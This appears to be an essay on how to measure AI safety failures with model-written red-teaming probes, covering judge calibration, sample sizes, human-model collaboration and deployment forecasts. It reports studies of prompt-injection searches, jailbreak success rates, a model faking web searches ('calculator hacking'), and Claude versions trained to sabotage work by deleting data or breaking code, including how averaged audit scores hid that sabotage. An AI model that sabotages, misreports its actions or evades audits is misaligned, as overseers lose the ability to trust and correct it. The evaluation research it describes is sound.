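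A rank correlation also cannot reveal a judge that is consistently too lenient. If a judge scored every transcript two points lower than a person would, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect, but transcripts that deserved a 7 or an 8 would no longer count as hits. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most often at the two extremes. They found no systematic error in the few large disagreements. Some involved transcripts full of jargon, and others were borderline cases that people could reasonably interpret differently.

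Scoring the same transcript several times is not a substitute for human labels, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. GPT-5's scores varied considerably between repetitions while the Claude models' scores hardly changed, but this doesn't show that the Claude models' scores were more accurate.

Correcting a success rate for the judge's mistakes also takes more than 40 labels. Suppose 20 of 40 transcripts show the behaviour and the judge catches 18 of them. Its estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. False alarms are rarer, so measuring them takes even more labels. Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 3% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 harmless transcripts. It usually takes less work to read every transcript the judge flags, which exposes the false alarms directly, and to label a random sample of the others to look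 for missed failures.

### Criteria that change during reading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often don't know what they are looking for before they start, although calibration assumes they do. The team built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a model's outputs, writes automatic checks for each criterion, and compares the checks with a person's "good" and "bad" grades. Nine practitioners tried it, nearly all on a task where a model picked out the named entities in 100 tweets.

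Several participants changed their criteria as they graded. Some added new ones when they found a new kind of error. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. One admitted to giving a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading, so nobody can fix a rubric completely in advance.

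Nine people and one mild task are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. But the conclusion seems likely to hold for adversarial probes, since manipulation is surely harder to define in advance than a correct list of names.

The tester can read a pilot set first, revise the rubric, regrade the pilot set and only then finalise the wording. The judge's agreement with people should be measured on fresh transcripts, because a rubric will fit the examples that shaped it better than it fits others. Whoever revises the rubric should also not know which target wrote which reply, because they could, even unintentionally, set the criteria to favour the result they hoped for.

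People may also mean different things by the same rule. Two of the practitioners had a rule against hashtags and received the same automatic check, which looked for the hash symbol. One wanted to exclude any entity that appeared in a hashtag, and the other only wanted the symbol removed. The check matched only the second person's grades. A judge that agrees well with one curator may therefore agree less well with another, so a tester should have at least two people label some of the same transcripts.

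### How many items to read

Suppose a tester reads 100 probes drawn at random from a large set and finds no faults. If a share $p$ of the set is faulty, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting it equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

so the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the probes are faulty. For a sample of $n$ items without a fault, the limit is roughly $3/n$. It takes 300 clean items to put the rate below 1%, and 3,000 to put it below 0.1%. A single fault among the 100 raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

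This assumes that the reader recognises every fault. A reader who catches only 70% of them can conclude only that the rate is below about 4.2%. The limit also applies only to the set the sample came from, so if the generator writes another batch from a new seed, the tester has to sample again.

Random reading is a poor way to find rare faults. If 10 of 10,000 probes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including even one. The tester should look where faults are likely, such as in probes that every target fails, transcripts on which two judges disagree, and the first item in each family of rewordings. If 6 of the 10 faulty probes are among the 200 that a judge flags, a tester who reads those 200 can find all six, while a random sample of 200 would contain 0.2 faulty probes on average. But targeted reading doesn't show how common faults are in the whole set, so the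 tester also needs to read a random sample.

### People, software and both together

Software now clearly outperforms people at attacking models on some tasks, as OpenAI's GPT-Red did at prompt injection. Other recent studies have examined people and software working together.

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges hosted by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. Each challenge required breaking a protected language model. Users solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried by hand, 63.1% of those where they combined manual and automated sessions, and 76.9% of those where they used only automation. Manual solutions were sometimes about five times faster than automated ones.

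Automation may not have caused the difference in these figures, because users chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack script were probably more skilled and more determined. In some of the combined cases, the user may have turned to a script only after failing by hand, which would make the combination look worse than automation alone. Mulla and colleagues also labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so anyone who gave up after five tries counted as a manual failure.

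In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had the same people work with and without help from models, which avoids self-selection. They gave 71 students 12 minutes in each condition to find failures in a shopping assistant, and about half worked with help first. In the condition with help, one model suggested probes, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report.

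| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Success rate of probes the students wrote themselves | 4.4% | 12.9% |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Replies rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The help spread known strategies to more students but did not lead the group to new ones. Even without it, the students had together covered every strategy and type of failure on the researchers' lists. Of the 71 students, 35 found nothing in either condition.

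The rise in success is hard to interpret because the students decided whether their own attacks had worked, and when they had help, they had already seen a model's assessment. The flagging model reported a failure in 275 of 310 replies. The students kept its category of failure in 264 of these and submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged, but they counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successes. They apparently overruled the model on whether an attack had worked but left its other entries in the record, where a later reader could easily mistake them for human judgments. The study was also circular, because the helpers and the shopping assistant all ran on Gemini 2.5 models. Park and colleagues suggest that in future studies, experts who do not know the condition should judge the conversations.

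*Beyond Automation* (2026) found a similar gain in ordinary security testing, but also some losses. It compared 20 matched pairs of testers looking for weaknesses in computer systems, with one tester in each pair using a language model. Those with a model found an average of 9.4 serious weaknesses, compared with 4.1 for the others. As a group, they found 58 weaknesses that the unaided testers missed, but missed 16 that the unaided testers found, 11 of them serious. A tester without a model also had the highest individual score. The targets were not language models, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that replacing unaided people altogether would lose some findings.

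These studies compare people as attackers. None of them measures how much a test improves when people curate a large set of model-written probes, which is the comparison a tester would most want.

### Working with a generator

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to curation. It extends the earlier work on personas with an interface in which people write a persona, have a model adapt existing probes to it and then edit the results. Eleven industry practitioners first changed probes by hand for ten minutes, then used Rainbow Teaming's categories for ten minutes and personas for about thirty.

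Participants who edited the model's probes more had more successes ($r = 0.79$), while those who wrote more personas had fewer ($r = -0.68$). Deng and colleagues conclude that continuing to work on a probe is more productive than writing another persona. This is plausible, but each edit is also another attempt, and people who spent the session writing personas had less time to edit. With 11 participants, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from 0.35 to 0.94, and a single error could change either correlation noticeably. The paper describes one participant as having no successes, but elsewhere reports a successful attack by the same person.

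The interviews are more informative about what the participants and the model each contributed. All the participants were surprised by some of the probes that came from their own personas and said they would not have thought of them. Several found the model's suggestions useful even when they did not follow them, because the suggestions helped them think of something different. However, one participant noticed that most of the model's probes sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it, which none of the study's automatic scores would have detected.

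Because the sessions ran in a fixed order, practice may explain some of the participants' success with personas. The participants also broadly agreed that the tool should not replace human red-teamers, though people who do this work for a living could be expected to take that view.

### The case against relying on people

Human judgment is costly and gets worse as people tire. In the EvalGen study, some participants stopped after grading ten outputs, and three found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind at once. People are also worse than a short program at some checks, such as whether a text keeps to a word limit.

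Red-teaming can harm the people who do it. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares it with content moderation, in which people look at disturbing material all day, and argues that automation should protect red-teamers' well-being and help them develop their skills. Deng and colleagues found that some participants held back when they wrote a persona in the first person and went further with an invented character. Using an invented character may protect people, but it may also make the probes less like what real users would write.

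Curators often have similar backgrounds. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that institutions in richer countries create most of the datasets, largely in English. Hiring more curators from the same places would make the labels more consistent without adding perspectives from elsewhere.

Human-written items can be wrong as well. For one category, Perez and colleagues asked crowdworkers for questions testing whether a model knew it could solve complex text tasks, but the workers apparently misunderstood the instructions. One question asked whether someone could return the model to the exact state it was in at 7am. Perez and colleagues say such a misunderstanding is easier to correct when a model writes the questions, because researchers can look at its output within seconds and change the instructions.

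Curators may keep what they expected to find, and this is perhaps the hardest problem to detect. Suppose a generator produces 80 failures of a familiar kind and 20 of an unfamiliar kind. A curator accepts 90% of the familiar ones but only 40% of the unfamiliar ones, rejecting the rest because they look like mistakes. The curated set then contains 72 familiar failures and 8 unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar share has fallen from 20% to 10%. A model's suggestions can have a similar effect on people. Six of Park and colleagues' students said that the suggestions had narrowed what they tried, and one began writing probes in the same style. It would help reveal this bias if a second curator read some of the rejected items without having seen the first curator's reasons.

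### Dividing the work

Models can already take over tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing variations, correcting formatting, grouping similar probes, sorting transcripts for reading and scoring the clear cases. The Winogenerated pipeline handled most of these in 2022 with a much weaker model than today's.

Judging unclear cases and noticing unexpected faults are harder to hand over to a model, mainly because the tester would need human labels to check whether the model was doing them well. Better models will probably reduce the amount of labelling needed, but agreement between judges and generators cannot replace it as long as they make similar mistakes. A model may propose a good definition of which behaviour matters and where to draw the line, but the people who rely on the result still have to accept that it describes what they care about.

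At roughly two minutes per item, 40 hours is enough for 1,200 readings. A tester with 10,000 short probes could spend 50 of those readings settling the rubric, 300 checking random probes for faults, 200 calibrating the judge on replies, and the remaining 650 on targeted reading. If none of the 300 random probes had a fault, the fault rate would be below about 1%. If half of the 200 replies showed the behaviour and the judge caught 90 of those 100, the 95% interval for its detection rate would be about 83% to 94%.

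Long conversations with an auditor take much longer to review. If each takes 20 minutes to read, the same 40 hours cover only 120 transcripts. That is three times as many as Gupta and colleagues labelled, but only ten for each of 12 behaviours. A tester with 40 hours would learn more by measuring two or three behaviours properly.

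## What a result from model-written probes can be used to claim

Once the probes have run and people have read some of the transcripts, the tester has a few examples of bad behaviour and a success rate. They may want to claim that the target can show the behaviour, that it does so at a certain rate, that it does so more than another model, or that it never does. The method's faults weaken some of these claims much more than others. The tools' makers draw part of this distinction. Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for discovering a behaviour and Bloom for measuring how common it is, and Petri 3.0, which Anthropic announced in May 2026, combines the two.

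### That the behaviour can occur

One verified example supports the claim that a target model can fail in a particular way, whoever wrote the probe. If the target gave working instructions for a fraud, it doesn't matter that the model that wrote the probe came from the same developer, or that the probe was the fortieth rewording of an old one. A reader can check the reply directly, so the claim doesn't depend on agreement between related models.

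An example flagged by a judge or detector still needs to be verified. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) searched for prompt injections against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising states it has already reached and explores from there. Across 28 runs, they counted alerts, where a detector fired, separately from verified attacks, where injected text led directly to a successful dangerous action.

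One version of the search received bonus rewards for signs of a real attack. It produced 18 alerts, the most of the five versions compared, but no verified attacks. Another version, with prompts aimed at particular dangerous actions, produced 13 alerts and one verified attack. Each version ran only once, so the comparison doesn't prove that such rewards are harmful. But a tester who counted alerts as attacks would have reported 18 weaknesses, none of them confirmed.

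The reply also has to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts about political activities from an earlier study, which had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that complying with one prompt would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with seven would be borderline, and complying with two was plainly allowed.

Even a true example can mean little if the tester made many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, without any attack technique, and sampled 50 replies to each with sampling set to be highly random. The judge flagged at least one reply for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Testers should therefore report how many attempts they made to get an example. They should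 also show which words the target wrote, because Petri's auditor can write the beginning of the target's reply and let the target continue.

### How often it occurs

A rate depends on the generator's choice of scenarios. Suppose half the probes are of a kind that brings out the behaviour 20% of the time, and half are of a kind that does so 2% of the time. The success rate is 11%. If the first kind makes up only 1% of real use, the rate there is

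$$0.01 \times 20\% + 0.99 \times 2\% \approx 2.2\%$$

If $w_k$ is the share of real use that belongs to kind $k$ and $s_k$ is the success rate on probes of that kind, the reweighted rate is $\sum_k w_k s_k$. The tester can calculate it without running more probes.

The calculation works only if the tester knows the shares and has probes of every kind that matters, and if those probes resemble real requests of the same kind. The last condition fails if the generator kept only probes that had already succeeded. Both $s_k$ would then be too high, and reweighting could not correct them.

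Reweighting also changes which probes matter most for precision. In the example, almost all of the 2.2% comes from the kind with the low success rate. If the tester ran 100 probes of that kind and two succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 0.6% to 7%, so the reweighted rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 7%. A test designed to find failures consists mostly of probes of the other kind, which hardly affect the reweighted rate.

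Petri's scores also depend on the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic treats them as meaningful mainly in relative terms. If 20 of 181 seeds gave the target an opportunity to deceive and it did so in half of them, its deception rate would be 5.5%. Adding 20 more such seeds would raise the rate to about 10%, although the target had not changed.

### Starting from real conversations

Developers with access to usage data don't have to invent the mix of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses real conversations instead. They take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model then marks the replies, and the share that shows a behaviour is the forecast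 of its rate after release.

They tested the method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For comparison, they used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. People wrote these prompts, but they were selected much as a search would select them, by keeping the ones that succeeded. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 in five of the nine categories that both methods cover.

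| Category | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Actual rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The rate on challenging prompts was about 60 times the rate in actual use for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor converts the first rate into the second. The order of the categories also reversed, with violence more than twice as common as sexual content on the challenging prompts but one-eighth as common in actual use.

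The forecasts were much closer, generally within a factor of two to five, with one large exception. GPT-5.4 used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web ("calculator hacking") 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulation and the real service. Their forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they usually did better where a rate had changed by at least half. Because the same grader marked the forecasts and the real replies, a mistake it made on both would not show up as a forecasting error.

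Real conversations also look much less like tests. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real use. The rate for the simulated conversations was close to the rate for real use.

The method has limits that better graders would not remove. The main sample left out business customers, API use, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to have their data used. Past conversations also cannot show what people will ask once a model has new abilities. When the model uses tools, another model has to simulate the results. In a separate study of coding sessions inside OpenAI, a judge could hardly tell simulated continuations from real ones, but only after the simulator was given the original session, the matching codebase and other aids.

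Outside testers usually have no such data. When Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That may be accurate enough for a rough estimate of a chatbot's behaviour, and is probably better than treating an adversarial success rate as a forecast. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that can run audits with the target's real standing instructions and software. This is a more limited remedy, because the scenarios are still invented and don't form a realistic mix.

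### That one model shows it more than another

A comparison between two models can be sound even when their measured failure rates are wrong, because an error that affects both models equally may cancel out. But the mix of scenarios can change which model looks worse. Suppose model A fails on 20% of one kind of probe and 2% of another, and model B fails on 10% and 6%. With equal numbers of each kind, A looks worse, at 11% against 8%. If the first kind makes up 1% of real use, B is worse, at 6.0% against 2.2%. The order changes when the first kind makes up about 29% of the mix. The ranking holds for any mix only if one model does worse on every kind, so a comparison should report the kinds separately.

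Comparing success rates also requires counting successes by the same rule. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% success for its own attack method, based on the most promising of 392 replies to each prompt, and 31% for a rival method, based on a single reply. They also cite a case in which changing the judge reversed which model had the higher success rate. The rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

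Gupta and colleagues tested how stable Bloom's rankings are when its settings change. They ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour an option linked to themselves when asked for a neutral choice. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W. For $m$ rankings of $n$ models,

$$W = \frac{12\,D}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $D$ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model ends up with the same total. The last column of the table converts it into the average rank correlation between two settings.

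| Setting that varied | Number of settings | Kendall's W | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples given to Bloom (0 to 4) | 5 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Maximum conversation length (1 to 10 turns) | 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | 4 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the rankings as mostly robust to the number of examples and the conversation length, and more sensitive to reasoning effort. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly all configurations. If one of four models always ranks last, Kendall's W cannot fall below 0.6, and it averages about 0.7 even when the other three are in random order. The values of 0.66 and 0.63 for the number of examples and conversation length therefore don't show that the order of the other three was stable. The value of 0.38 for reasoning effort means that Sonnet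 4.5 cannot have ranked last without a tie at every level of effort.

Bloom did better at detecting large differences. For example, it distinguished nine of ten deliberately altered models from their baselines. It ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model unaltered, and repeated this three times. The judge could not see the instructions that gave the altered model its trait.

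This is good evidence that a high score reflects the behaviour, but released models usually differ from each other less than a model differs from its deliberately altered copy. With 50 conversations per model and rates around 30%, a difference must be about 18 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

Chance in the search itself can also affect the result. Bhatt and colleagues ran two versions of their search with five random seeds each. (A random seed is a number that starts a program's random choices, and is unrelated to the seeds from which probes are generated.) One version gave 2, 0, 1, 3 and 3 alerts, and the other gave 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2. The second version's count therefore ranged from 0 to 16 across random seeds. The eightfold spread that they attribute to the random seed actually compares the two versions on the first random seed, 16 alerts against 2.

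The gap between the averages of 1.8 and 4.6, which seems to favour the second version, comes entirely from the first random seed. Without that seed, both averages are 1.75. Most of the study's other comparisons used only that seed, so they could be equally misleading. Using the same seed for every run does not solve the problem, because three runs that shared a seed produced 7, 0 and 0 alerts.

An advantage of comparing successive models is that testers can later check the results against real use. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a type of harmful content had changed by at least half from one GPT-5 model to the next. The simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. In three of the six cases the challenging prompts missed, both models had scored zero on those prompts.

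### That a model does not show it

Results from model-written probes are weakest as evidence that a behaviour is absent. A success rate of zero does not by itself establish that the target never shows the behaviour. The generator may never have written the right probe, the target may have recognised the test, or the judge may have missed the failures.

In the table for GPT-5.4, the challenging prompts drew no unsafe replies about extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, yet both kinds occurred in use. Extremist content appeared in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies, so a tester would need about 65,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

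A tester can make a limited claim of absence by stating what the test would have detected. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and found none. They take this as evidence that no new kind occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000, which assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. They support that assumption with one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before an earlier release. Even a sample of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

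Planting a behaviour in a model is another way to find out what a test would miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 seeds, and a researcher had two hours to work out which models were which.

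The researcher got all five right, but the automated audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its summary or average scores. It had found the evidence against the other two, and its scores for individual transcripts were almost always high for sabotage. The sabotage was hard to see in the averages, partly because the harmless versions also misbehaved. If 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 1, the average rises by only 0.04. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

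An unremarkable average is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour is absent, even when the probes have worked. The researcher's success supports the stronger claim that this kind of audit, with a person involved, would probably catch a model that sabotages openly. But three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. Treutlein and colleagues also did not train the models to hide, and they warn that a model would be much harder to catch if it recognised the audit or made its sabotage look like honest mistakes.

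### What a report has to disclose

A reader who sees only a success rate can't tell which of these claims it supports. Each item in the table lets the reader check for a particular fault.

| What to disclose | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The generator, its version and settings, and what it refused to write | Look for a relation to the target or judge, and for missing topics |
| The seeds, and the results for each kind of scenario | Reweight the rate to a different mix |
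| The judge, and its error rates for each target | See whether a gap between targets could come from the judge |
| The number of distinct techniques, and how the tester grouped the probes | Estimate the effective sample size |
| The share of probes and transcripts that people read, and how they chose them | Set a limit on the rate of undetected faults |
| The attempts per probe, and the results of repeated runs | Compare like with like, and see how much is chance |
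| Results for each generator separately | See whether a ranking survives a change of generator |

Some of this is already common practice. Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish Bloom's seed file with any result. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), which used a language model as the attacker, repeated six combinations of target and scenario three times with identical settings. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points.

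The percentages are consistent with runs of only six or ten tasks, in which one task would change the rate by 17 or 10 points. According to the study, the full set of 320 tasks per model makes the overall figures stable. That is plausible, but it doesn't make the rate for a single scenario more precise.

Independence also matters, but it does not replace disclosure. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. The user still chooses the auditor and judge models, and those models' tendencies affect the results no matter who maintains the software.

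Testers also need to keep detailed records from the start. Chouldechova and colleagues often could not tell from papers or their published code how researchers had calculated a success rate. The logs were also not detailed enough to reanalyse, so they ran new experiments. A record of every probe, reply and verdict would let someone else apply a different judge or counting rule. If publishing the probes would help attackers, the tester can publish counts by scenario, technique and generator, which are enough to reweight a rate or check a ranking.
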